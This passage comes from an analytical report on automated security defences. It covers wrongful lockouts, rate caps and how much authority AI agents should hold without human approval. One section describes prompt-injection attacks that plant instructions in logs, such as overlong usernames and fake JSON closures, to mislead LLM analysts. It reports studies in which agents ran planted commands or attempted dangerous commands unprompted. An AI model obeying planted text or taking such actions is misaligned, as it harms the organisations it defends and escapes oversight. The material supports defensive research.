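The thresholds for the invented company are based on the assumption that each mistake is a separate event that interrupts one person's work for a few minutes or a morning. But one faulty signal can feed thousands of decisions, so real mistakes can affect thousands of people at once. Attackers can also cause mistakes deliberately, by provoking restrictions on innocent users or making the defence miss an intrusion.

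### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday 19 April 2025, Microsoft's Entra ID began blocking people whose passwords it had wrongly flagged as leaked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how one of them, the site's own author, could not sign in to Microsoft Teams. The organisation's logs showed that a new application, MACE Credential Revocation, had appeared in its directory at 05:00:42 UTC. At 05:01, the application invalidated the author's refresh tokens. Entra ID also listed the account as risky because of "leaked credentials", and that rating caused the block.

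Microsoft's support staff later sent customers an explanation, which Office 365 for IT Pros reproduces. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft had discovered that it was logging some users' short-lived refresh tokens internally, instead of only metadata about them. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Invalidating them generated, by mistake, alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had used the tokens without permission.

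Invalidating the tokens was a sensible and mild restriction, since users only had to sign in again. The false alerts caused the damage, because Entra ID treats a leaked password as evidence that the whole account is compromised, and organisations can configure Entra ID to block risky users automatically.

Early accounts of the cause differed. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) attributed the lockouts to the rollout of the new application, although it also quoted Microsoft's statement about the tokens. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, one customer was given an error code for an access policy, and another was told there was a regional outage, though nobody had reported one. The application and token explanations are compatible, since the application could have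 delivered alerts triggered by the token invalidation. But Microsoft's statement does not mention the application, and it dates the alerts to Sunday 20 April, a day after the lockout appears in the author's logs. The logs are better evidence of when the trouble started.

In its statement, Microsoft said only that the logging error affected "a small percentage of users", without giving the number of locked accounts. One account was affected in the author's organisation, and others reported several. Microsoft's service status page showed no problem, so administrators could not easily tell the false alarm from a real leak. The author suspected a mistake but reset the password anyway, which restored access because Entra ID accepts a reset as a remedy for this kind of risk. A reset is quick for someone who can do it without help.

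### Blocked programs and crashed machines

Security software has made similar mistakes with programs. In January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender caused a rule against malicious Office macros to delete shortcuts from the Start menus and taskbars of Windows computers. The programs were still installed, but many users could not find them. Correcting the rule did not restore the shortcuts, so Microsoft published scripts to recreate them.

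In March 2025, Defender began quarantining WinRing0, a driver that many fan-control and hardware-monitoring programs use. The driver has a known security flaw, so the detection had some basis, but this one decision disabled harmless programs that relied on it.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed its software and took Windows down too. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike's software had not judged any of them to be under attack, so a higher threshold for containment would not have prevented the outage. Releasing the file to a few machines first could have revealed the fault before it spread. The same precaution works for detection rules, although most customers go without the new rule during the trial.

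### Why a low error rate gives little protection

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly locked by its defence on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, about ten people are locked out on a typical day, and almost never more than 25. A help desk that restores 20 accounts an hour can clear a typical day's lockouts in half an hour.

Now suppose that the defence makes no individual mistakes, but on one day in a thousand a faulty signal flags everyone. The average error rate is the same, but on that day the help desk has 500 hours of work and its own staff are locked out too. A vendor's claim of 99% precision does not rule this out, because the figure may come from a period in which no such fault occurred.

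A cap on the rate of automatic actions limits the damage. The company could allow the defence to lock at most 50 accounts an hour without approval. The defence would rarely reach the cap on an ordinary day, and a faulty signal would lock out 50 people in the first hour instead of 10,000.

The cap also limits automatic lockouts during a real attack on 500 accounts, when the company needs the defence most. An attacker might deliberately exhaust the cap by provoking lockouts of 50 unimportant accounts before using the one he wants. The company can reduce both problems by giving administrators' accounts a separate cap and by having the defence require a passkey, instead of doing nothing, once it reaches a cap.

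Another remedy is to require two independent signals before a lockout. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of legitimate users and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only one legitimate user in a million. However, requiring both signals means missing more attacks. If each detector independently catches 90% of attackers, both will flag only 81%. The company can limit this loss by issuing a challenge after one signal and a lockout only after both.

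Signals that look separate may share a source. In April 2025, when an error at Microsoft produced false leaked-password alerts, a rule requiring both an alert and a high risk rating could have counted the same mistake twice, because the alert contributed to the rating. A login from an unfamiliar device would have been a better second signal, since the error could not have produced it. But a rule requiring that signal would miss an attacker working from the victim's own computer.

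### Lockouts as a weapon

A service that disables an account after a few wrong passwords lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner. In *Addressing Online Dictionary Attacks with Login Histories and Humans-in-the-Loop*, Stubblebine and van Oorschot (2004) give this risk and the cost of help-desk calls as reasons to avoid lockouts. They warn that increasing the delay after each failed login to an account can have similar side effects.

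They built on a scheme that Pinkas and Sander proposed in 2002, which uses CAPTCHA puzzles. After a successful login, the service stores a cookie on the user's device. From then on, the right password works immediately on that device but leads to a puzzle on any other. The service responds to a wrong password with a puzzle in only a fraction of cases, perhaps 10%, and otherwise refuses it at once.

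An attacker who receives a puzzle cannot tell whether he has guessed the password until he solves it. Repeating a guess does not help, because the service always treats a given username and password the same way. If the password is equally likely to be any of 10,000 candidates, he has to solve about 500 puzzles on average to find it.

Stubblebine and van Oorschot made this harder by counting recent failed logins on each account. Once the count reaches a threshold, every further wrong guess triggers a puzzle, which raises the attacker's average to about 5,000 puzzles. The owner can still log in from her usual device without solving any, however many guesses the attacker has made. To limit the usefulness of a stolen cookie, the service stores one only on devices the user says she trusts, and cancels it after too many failures.

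The scheme has weaknesses that its designers recognised. An attacker can relay the puzzles to other people, for example by hacking a popular website and making its visitors solve one before they can continue. AI agents can now solve many of the puzzles too. Counting failures by account also does little against *password spraying*, in which an attacker spreads guesses across many accounts. An attacker who tries four passwords on each of 100,000 accounts can make 400,000 guesses without reaching a threshold of five on any of them.

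In 2017, X-Force, IBM's security research group, investigated several organisations where hundreds to thousands of employees had lost access to their computers and servers in quick succession. The cause was QakBot, malware designed to steal from business bank accounts. To spread to other machines, it collected usernames and tried obvious passwords, such as the username itself, the username backwards and entries from a built-in list. In some organisations, the failed attempts triggered the account lockout rule of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls access to Windows networks.

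The criminals probably didn't want the attention that the lockouts attracted. Threatpost, which interviewed one of IBM's researchers, called the lockouts "simply a side effect" of the malware. But someone who wanted to stop a company from working could cause lockouts on purpose, without guessing any password correctly.

Defences now rely more on limits on failed logins from each source. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID describes a "smart lockout" that counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately, so a stranger's wrong guesses need not lock out the owner at her usual location. If the organisations hit by QakBot had counted failures by machine, they could have blocked the infected computers without locking employees' accounts.

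Attackers can evade these limits by spreading their guesses over many hijacked computers. The limits can also harm innocent people, since one infected laptop may use up the allowance for a whole office that shares its address. Defenders therefore also look for patterns across accounts. Elastic's detection rule *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* treats a large number of affected users relative to attempts as a sign of password spraying. Its guidance also lists a misconfigured program with an outdated password as a possible cause of lockouts, so a burst of lockouts alone does not justify further automatic blocking.

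Organisations also need a way in when their administrators are locked out. IBM X-Force recommends an emergency administrator account with a random name, set up to alert the security team whenever anyone tries to use it. The account is useful only if the automated defence cannot lock it, but that exemption also makes it valuable to an attacker. It therefore needs strong protection, such as a security key kept in a safe. It also needs regular testing.

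### Changing what counts as normal

A defence that learns from a user's history can also learn from an intruder's logins. In the earlier risk-score example, a login from a new network scored 0.67, above the threshold of 0.1, so the service issued a challenge. Suppose an attacker on that network copies the victim's browser details and passes the challenge by relaying her code. He then logs in often, and the service adds each successful login to her history.

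Once his network accounts for a tenth of her recorded logins, the network ratio is 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2 instead of 2. His score falls to about 0.067, and the service stops challenging him.

The service can make this *baseline poisoning* harder by leaving doubtful logins out of the history until stronger proof, such as a passkey, confirms them. It can also compare recent behaviour with an older record that new logins do not change. Both measures make the service slower to adapt to legitimate changes, so someone who moves house or starts a new job will face more challenges.

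An attacker can also stay below a threshold without changing it. The bookkeeper in the invented intrusion usually opens about 20 invoices an hour. If the attacker copies another 20 an hour during a 40-hour week, he takes 800 without triggering a limit set to catch 300 in a minute. A weekly total might reveal him, but it might also flag the bookkeeper at the end of the financial year. Staying below the threshold still means he needs 15 hours, rather than a minute, to copy 300 invoices, which gives the defence more time to notice other signs of the intrusion.

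### Instructions hidden in logs and emails

A language model that investigates alerts is vulnerable to prompt injection through the logs it reads, because they contain a lot of text that attackers write, including the web addresses they request, the browser descriptions they send and the usernames they try.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates this with failed Windows logins. The researcher had read that usernames could contain only 20 characters, but the test machine recorded 120 in both the username and the domain field. That was enough to instruct the model to replace the attacking computer's name and address with those of a payroll workstation, and not to mention the change. The model's summary named the payroll workstation. A defence that isolated machines based on such summaries would have cut off the wrong machine. LevelBlue reported the long fields to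 Microsoft, which decided that they did not need immediate attention.

Attackers have already tried similar tricks. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) describes a phishing email from August 2025 with hidden instructions meant to confuse the AI tools that security teams use to sort messages. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) cites malware that contained a request to answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED". These cases provide little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

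Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often instructions added to logs misled a model acting as a security analyst. They generated artificial logs of attacks, added the instructions and asked the model to classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. The instructions succeeded if they made the model call the event harmless, leave out the danger or advise doing nothing.

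Commands to ignore earlier instructions never worked in the classification task. False claims of authority, such as a note from a "SOC admin" that the event was approved, made the unprotected model classify 68% of malicious events as benign. In the summary task, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict succeeded 96% of the time. The model usually left out the attack or played it down rather than calling the event benign outright, so a check for false verdicts would have missed the problem.

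Pandey and Bhujang then added protections that marked the log fields as untrusted data, filtered out suspicious phrases, or restricted the model's answers to fixed forms. The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with restricted answers, the best defence. That average overstates the protection because it includes kinds of attack that almost never worked. An attacker who picked the most effective kind would still have succeeded 33% of the time in classification, 38% in summaries and 20% in recommendations. The study used only one older model, GPT-4o mini, so the rates may not apply to current models.

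Nakajima tested an agent that examines computers after an intrusion. The agent received its data in JSON, a format that uses brackets and labels to separate pieces of information. Nakajima hid text in the settings of a scheduled task on the compromised machine. The text contained closing brackets, to make the agent misread where the data ended, followed by an instruction to report that it had found no threat. The table shows how often this worked in 50 trials for each combination of model and request.

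| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON answer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

Requiring a strict format helped far more in Nakajima's study than in Pandey and Bhujang's. One reason may be that Nakajima's request also set out the steps of the investigation, whereas Pandey and Bhujang imposed the fixed form only after the model had read the log and produced an answer. Nakajima also used the same kind of planted text throughout, so the result does not show how well the strict format would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

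### When the model can run commands

The consequences are worse if the model can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. The agents had powers similar to those of security responders, though they were not acting as such. The logs contained commands disguised as repair instructions, and the test system intercepted whatever the agents tried to run.

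When the prompt allowed agents to fix problems, they tried to run the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Recognising the attack did not always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it attempted another command that Shah classed as dangerous. Llama also attempted dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so an agent like this would be risky even without an attacker.

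Filters meant to detect planted instructions mostly failed. Microsoft's detected one of 32 and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Shah suggests that timestamps, service names and error messages make the instructions look like ordinary operational text.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, show that an outsider can both plant the text and start the agent. Earlier attacks on automated defences, which they cite, required the attacker to already control part of the network. Their program finds a website's public pages and sends faulty requests that cause errors. The system logs these errors, along with whatever text the requests contained, and enough errors trigger an alert that starts the agent.

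The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and recommends a repair that helps the attacker, without using obvious commands. In one demonstration on a test social network, the text attributed the errors to an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had chosen. The agent accepted this explanation and added the server's exact version number, which it had looked up itself. A human reviewer would have found the agent's proposal more convincing than the attacker's text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack had an average success rate of 90% against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

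Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes user-written text from the logs before the agent reads them. They report that it blocked the attacks without reducing the agent's performance, because diagnosing a fault rarely depends on what a user typed. This defence is harder to apply to a security responder, because a suspicious web address or username may be the main evidence of an attack, and removing it could hide the intrusion as effectively as a planted instruction would.

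### Separating judgement from action

A model that can be misled should not be able to restrict people directly. In Shah's tests, telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything cut the rate at which most of them ran the planted command to nearly 0%, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. Removing a model's ability to run commands is therefore safer than telling it not to run them.

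A defence can do this by letting the model request only restrictions from a short list. Each request must name a target and the log records that justify it. A separate, conventional program then looks up the original records, checks that they concern that target, applies the cap and any requirement for a second signal, and either carries out or rejects the request. In LevelBlue's test, the original record still held the attacking computer's real name in a field that the planted text had not changed, so such a program would have detected that the request named a different machine and rejected it.

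Shah proposes a similar check on commands. It would approve requests to read data, block shell commands and changes to access permissions, and refer other changes to a person. Shah expects this to stop most of the attacks even if nobody recognises the planted text, but did not test it as a complete defence.

These checks cannot stop a model from overlooking an intrusion. Nakajima found that restricting the agent's permissions prevented attackers from using it to run commands, but not from hiding evidence or casting suspicion on a legitimate program. Pandey and Bhujang recommend allowing a model to advise inaction only when a program can verify the evidence for it. A stricter version would let the model add suspicion but never cancel an alert that a rule has raised. That would remove much of the reason for using a model, since security teams want help dismissing false alarms.

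Verifying log records and requiring several signals to agree cannot stop an attacker who provides real evidence. Someone who controls a payroll computer could run a noisy password-stealing tool on payday just to have the machine isolated. Both checks would pass, and the defence would be right to isolate it. The company can only prepare to limit the disruption, for example by keeping a clean spare machine ready to run the payroll.

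## How much authority to grant without human approval

Even when an automated defence correctly detects an attacker on a payroll computer, someone must have decided beforehand whether it may isolate the machine on payday without human approval. *Pre-authorisation* is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions, instead of case-by-case approval. Governments, researchers and vendors broadly accept it for small actions that are easy to undo, but they disagree about larger ones and about how much human approval adds.

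### Two Australian rules that seem to conflict

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is government guidance from May 2026 for people who run security teams. It advises them to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and to get human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions".

A login challenge is hard to classify under these two rules. It affects one session, and the user can end it in seconds by passing. But it also changes the session's state, because a working session is now blocked until the user proves their identity. Read literally, the rules would require a person to approve every challenge, which is impractical at login.

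The literal reading would also cover rate limits, revoked sessions and every other restriction, because each changes the state of something. An AI tool could then do little on its own except read logs and write reports, so there would be no need to require that its actions be reversible. It makes more sense to treat "preapproved" as a form of human approval and to keep case-by-case approval for actions with serious consequences. This reading fits other parts of the guidance, which suggest that AI could carry out several response plans at once during simultaneous incidents, with human oversight for high-impact decisions, and that a person should approve destructive or irreversible recovery steps.

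A login challenge qualifies for pre-authorisation, provided the user can pass it. The same challenge locks out someone who has left their phone at home, and only the help desk can reverse the lockout.

The guidance covers AI tools, including AI features inside existing security products. It seems not to cover a fixed rule that suspends accounts, even if the rule locks out the same people. The difference is partly justified, because a fixed rule is predictable and planted text cannot manipulate it. But a lockout is just as bad for the employee either way, so a company should apply the same limits to AI tools and fixed rules.

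The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the same month, is stricter. The directorate wrote it with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It covers all kinds of AI agents and recommends them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out an agent that reads a company's security logs, let alone one that suspends accounts.

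Its more detailed advice is easier to apply to defence. Organisations should classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval where a mistake could do serious damage, as with system resets or the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could plant text that causes the agent to classify a drastic action as routine.

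For moderately risky actions, the joint guidance suggests approval by several agents instead of a person. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so the record-checking program described earlier seems like a better second check. The guidance also recommends giving agents more independence in stages and restricting their permissions automatically when they behave unexpectedly, which applies graduated friction to the defence itself.

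Britain's NCSC has published interim advice on AI agents while it works on formal guidance. According to DIGIT, the agency advises organisations to base the level of human involvement on what could happen if an agent acts unexpectedly, and not to rely on prompts alone to control it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to recent incidents and to a July safety assessment in which researchers found 19 instances, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations.

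### Limits for defences that act faster than people

Some defences have to act before anyone could approve them. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. They call the difference between that speed and the speed of human authorisation the "governance latency gap". They propose building control into the system's design instead of exercising it at the moment of action.

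One proposal sets out four principles: limits on autonomous action, thresholds for involving a person, records that outsiders can audit, and coordination with neighbours the action may affect. The first principle requires an *autonomy envelope*, a document that lists the permitted actions, the equipment the defence must never alter, how long an action may last without renewal, and what the system does if its sensors fail. For a power grid, the envelope might allow the defence to isolate part of the network but not to change the logic of its protective relays.

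The second principle takes the form of a rule. The system must escalate to a person and restrict its own actions if

$$t > T \quad\text{or}\quad c < \tau_C \quad\text{or}\quad r > \tau_R \quad\text{or}\quad x > \tau_X$$

Here *c* is the system's confidence, *r* is the risk and *x* is the effect on outside parties. The paper does not define *t*, which is presumably how long the action has lasted. Each is compared with a limit that operators and regulators set in advance.

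The confidence test suits a grid better than a login page. When a login comes from an unfamiliar network, confidence is low, and the right response is a mild restriction applied without human approval. The test would work better if each restriction had its own confidence threshold, like the rising thresholds that Hammar and Stadler derived.

If nobody answers, the rule leaves the defence with reduced authority, which protects users from the defence's mistakes but not from the intruder. An attacker who knew the limits could trigger many uncertain alerts, wait for the defence to restrict itself and then begin the real attack. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe their grid scenario as stylised and consider fully agentic defence largely conceptual or at an early stage.

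*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) took up this question earlier. It is a joint report by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* calls the trained defensive agents of the time "rudimentary" but the obstacles surmountable, and recommends frameworks for weighing risks against benefits, with thresholds for authorising an agent to act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, writing about the report, points out that a defence loses its speed advantage if it must wait for human approval. CETaS published a risk-based assessment of the subject in 2024, which later researchers cite for the view that unattended cyber defence is not yet ordinary practice, while supervised teams of people and software are becoming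 useful.

Critics of requiring approval at every step argue that it slows the response too much. The Computer Weekly opinion piece *Assume autonomy* argues that time spent validating and escalating becomes the weakness when an attacker can automatically chain together the stages of an intrusion. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the software company Dariel, told IT-Online that a company can automate a whole investigation and still have the response "sitting with one person waiting to approve it".

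*Assume autonomy* sets four conditions for automated defence: it must understand what it is acting on, its actions must be narrow, staff must be able to reverse them quickly, and the reasons for them must be visible. Slankamenac would let an agent isolate one laptop but require approval for actions that are harder to reverse or reach further, and forbid some altogether. He would enforce this through the agent's permissions, because an agent will only "probably" follow an instruction in a prompt. He also expects a company's leaders to accept that one or two per cent of immediate actions may be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

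These conditions are close to the Australian ones. The disagreement is about intermediate steps, such as suspending an account, and about what should happen when nobody responds, since a defence that needs approval would then do nothing.

With a veto, the system acts unless a person stops it. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) proposes one for OpPic, a demonstration program modelled on naval radar and air traffic control. OpPic clears out possible malware by restarting its main component from a clean copy. Before restarting, it would switch to a simpler backup and show the user a countdown, with buttons to restart at once or postpone, though not indefinitely.

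A company could apply the same countdown to account suspensions by giving an analyst 60 seconds to object. If she was asleep, the defence would still act. But an intruder who had taken over her account could object too, so the company would have to limit the number of vetoes. Finner and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO also describe cases in which a person should stop the defence from acting, such as to keep an important radar running even though it is probably compromised. Their study leaves out authentication, so applying the countdown to accounts extends their idea.

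### SecODD's permitted combinations

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, a paper from October by researchers in South Korea, borrow their central idea from self-driving cars. A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, for example on a motorway in dry weather. SecODD defines a similar domain for automated defence:

$$ODD_{sec} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

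*A* is the set of asset types, *T* the time windows, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. The right-hand side contains every combination of one item from each set, and the organisation authorises only some of them. It might let the defence slow a test server on an ordinary afternoon but not during a migration. Kang and colleagues give this example for a company:

| Dimension | Permitted | Forbidden |
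|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live operations, sandboxed identities | Roles that control live systems, services for customers |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, new releases, periods when changes are banned |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, slow down, isolate one machine | Revoke everyone's credentials, change policy for other organisations |

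Some of the forbidden combinations are allowed if two people approve them. The organisation can also temporarily widen the domain in which the defence may act without human approval. For example, it could let the defence isolate a live machine when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has shown that the defence's own software is intact.

Specifying combinations is more precise than listing permitted actions, but it takes work. Five types of asset, three time windows, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses make 315 combinations. A company is unlikely to consider each one, so it would probably forbid everything and then list exceptions. The example also omits the most common case, an ordinary employee's account. This is neither a sandboxed identity nor a role that controls live systems, so the company would have to classify it before using the framework to decide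 whether a defence may suspend it.

At any moment the agent is in one of four control states:

| State | The agent's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀, advisory | It proposes and a person decides | A response plan waiting for an analyst |
| *s*₁, reversible | It acts if staff can undo the action within a set time | Quarantining a machine for minutes |
| *s*₂, high-impact | It acts with pre-authorisation, and a person must review the action afterwards | Freezing a program's account on a critical system |
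| *s*₃, halt | It stops, keeping only minimal authority | Operators have lost confidence in it |

Kang and colleagues also want to measure human oversight. They define the *intervention probability*, *P*ᵢₙₜ, as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time, given the agent's state and the time of day. The organisation estimates it from response records, tests of the override channels and confirmation of who is on call. Suppose staff stopped a test action within five minutes in 45 of 50 daytime drills, but in only 24 of 40 at night. The estimated probability is then 0.9 by day and 0.6 by night, which could justify giving the agent less authority then.

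After an incident, this probability enters a formula for the accountability of the organisation that deployed the agent:

$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{outside the domain}] + \beta\,(1 - P_{int}) + \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{safe harbour violated}]$$

Each bracketed term is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The organisation or its regulator chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. The *safe harbour* consists of seven conditions, including independent testing, tamper-evident logs, rehearsed rollbacks and timely incident reports, but it offers no legal immunity.

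In the drill example, if all three weights are 1 and the organisation meets the seven conditions, a permitted action at night scores 0.4 and a forbidden action by day scores 1.1. A forbidden action at night scores 2.4 if the organisation has also broken a condition. Kang and colleagues intend the score to structure an investigation rather than calculate damages, with each term pointing to records that someone can check.

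The formula has no term for harm. Locking one account and locking 10,000 receive the same score if both actions fall outside the domain. The formula also scores only actions that the agent took, so if the agent detected an intruder copying a database and did nothing, there would be no action to score. An organisation could therefore minimise *L* by restricting the agent until it was useless.

### When a wrong clock looks like an attack

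Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. In the first, an agent sees a program rename many files on an important server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server. The program is actually carrying out an approved migration, and the isolation cuts customers off from a service. The action fell outside the domain because the defence had no record of the migration. Staff could still override the agent and reverse the isolation. Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent only advise when it lacks information about planned changes, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before acting.

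This example shows that actions are hard to sort by severity. The agent also freezes a program's account on the critical server, and Kang and colleagues place the incident in the reversible state, *s*₁. Yet they use almost the same action to illustrate the high-impact state, *s*₂. If the people who defined the categories can place nearly the same action in both, a company's staff will too, probably during an incident.

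The second failure is a mass lockout. Many authenticator apps calculate each code from a shared secret and the current time, so the app's and the service's clocks must roughly agree. During maintenance the clocks drift apart, and correct codes start to fail. An agent that protects credentials detects the burst of failures and concludes that someone is trying stolen passwords on many accounts. It then revokes credentials across the whole organisation, which it has permission to do.

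Kang and colleagues trace the failure through the records in five steps:

1. The agent was in the high-impact state, because revoking everyone's credentials is a high-impact action.
2. Clock drift during maintenance lay outside the conditions for which the company had authorised it.
3. The company had sent no maintenance signal, nobody had tested the agent on clock drift, and nothing limited how many accounts it could affect.
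4. The agent alerted a person only after it had acted, so human oversight failed.
5. The company suspends the agent's high-impact authority and removes organisation-wide revocation from the actions it can take alone.

From then on, both the security supervisor and the person responsible for identity systems would have to approve any high-impact action on identities. A maintenance notice or a clock fault would force the agent into the advisory or halted state. The company would replace revocation with narrower measures: rate limits on requests, step-up authentication, blocks on particular sources, challenges to individual sessions, or holds on selected accounts.

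Step-up authentication is a good substitute only if it does not depend on the broken clock. If the extra challenge asked for another code from the same app, every correct answer would fail, causing another mass lockout. A passkey would work because it does not need a clock. The plan also needs a person, or a simpler program with its own permissions, to impose these measures, because an agent that has halted or can only advise cannot do so.

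An attacker could also exploit the signals that reduce an agent's authority. Someone able to post a false maintenance notice or disturb the company's clocks could switch off the automatic defence before starting an intrusion. Kang and colleagues recognise that attackers will target the logs and safeguards around an agent, and these signals need the same protection.

Nobody has tested SecODD in a working security operations centre. The passes and failures in both scenarios follow from Kang and colleagues' assumptions about those scenarios. They acknowledge this and say the weights and limits need to be calibrated with override drills, incident records and trials in *shadow mode*, in which an agent records what it would have done but cannot act. For now, the framework can be used to find missing safeguards, but there is no evidence that companies using it have fewer wrongful lockouts.

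### Two rows of an autonomy matrix

A simpler scheme comes from Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, who presents his Security Autonomy Matrix on the website of the training organisation SANS. It is a table with one row for each security task in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. For each kind of action in the task, a security leader picks one of five levels:

- *Manual*: a person does all the work.
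- *Advisory*: the agent recommends and a person acts.
- *Supervised*: the agent acts after a person approves each action.
- *Conditional*: the agent acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- *Independent*: the agent acts and a person audits it afterwards.

Zeltser distinguishes reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting because a mistake does more harm in some than in others. An agent might read every mailbox without approval but need approval to delete a message. He would let an agent act alone only when staff can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads, and he points out that a company can often redesign an action to make it reversible. If the agent quarantines suspected phishing emails instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore a legitimate one, so the agent no longer needs approval for routine removals.

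The table below gives illustrative entries for two rows, shown as columns, for the invented engineering firm whose bookkeeper encountered a fake login page.

| Decision | Step-up authentication | Account suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independent for one session, Supervised once it has challenged 50 people in an hour | Conditional for an ordinary account after two independent signals, Supervised for administrators and for payroll staff on payday |
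| Accountable person | Head of identity systems | Head of security operations |
| Gate | The help desk can replace the challenge with another identity check | The on-call analyst reviews each suspension within 15 minutes and can lift it |
| Residual risk | An attacker relays a code, or an owner has no device. The firm issues passkeys and keeps a phone line open | The owner misses urgent work, or the attacker switches accounts. The firm caps suspensions and lends a clean laptop |
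| What reopens the decision | More than 5% of staff fail in a week, or the scoring model changes. Expires after six months | Two wrongful suspensions in a quarter, or the agent's model changes. Expires after three months |

The expiry dates follow Zeltser's principle that an agent should earn its autonomy through its record and hold it only for a limited time. A new model version requires a new decision because the record belongs to the old version. Repeating the decision could be a burden when vendors update their products every few weeks, and some vendors may not announce each change. A record is also a weak basis for granting autonomy over rare actions. An agent that has suspended 20 accounts without a mistake could still have a true error rate above 10%.

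Suspending an administrator by mistake can disrupt the whole firm, which is a reason to require human approval. But waiting for approval carries a serious risk, because an administrator's account is the one an intruder most wants. The firm could let the agent immediately revoke an administrator's sessions and demand a passkey, and require approval only for suspension. An intruder would lose access in minutes, while a genuine administrator could sign in again.

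### What "reversible" leaves out

All these schemes rely on reversibility, but the speed with which an administrator can re-enable an account is the wrong measure of it, because the person's loss can last much longer. Suppose a care agency offers an evening shift through an app at 17:55 and gives it to the first person who accepts. If the defence suspends a worker's account at 17:50 and restores it at 18:00, the worker loses a night's pay, even though the restriction is recorded as lasting ten minutes and fully reversed.

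A suspended user can miss a payment and incur a penalty, or miss a tender deadline and lose a contract. To decide whether a suspension is reversible, an organisation has to ask what the user could lose before regaining access and when that loss becomes final. The answer varies by person and hour, so a rule that permits suspension at noon may be wrong just before a deadline. SecODD's time windows could account for such deadlines, although Kang and colleagues use them for maintenance and other system changes.

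Failing to act can also cause permanent damage. Nobody can undo the theft of a customer database, and Hutchins makes the same point about ransomware. A rule based only on whether staff can reverse the defence's own action will favour waiting, even when waiting causes the permanent damage.

Limiting each action to a narrow scope has a similar weakness, because an agent that suspends one account at a time can still lock out a whole organisation. A ban on organisation-wide revocation therefore needs to be combined with an hourly cap like the one described earlier.

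### Whether approval adds judgement

People who oversee software tend to trust it too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable gauges contradicted it.

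Repeated warnings cause another problem, because people who dismiss most alerts can easily dismiss an important one. In their review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, though many of those overrides were medically reasonable.

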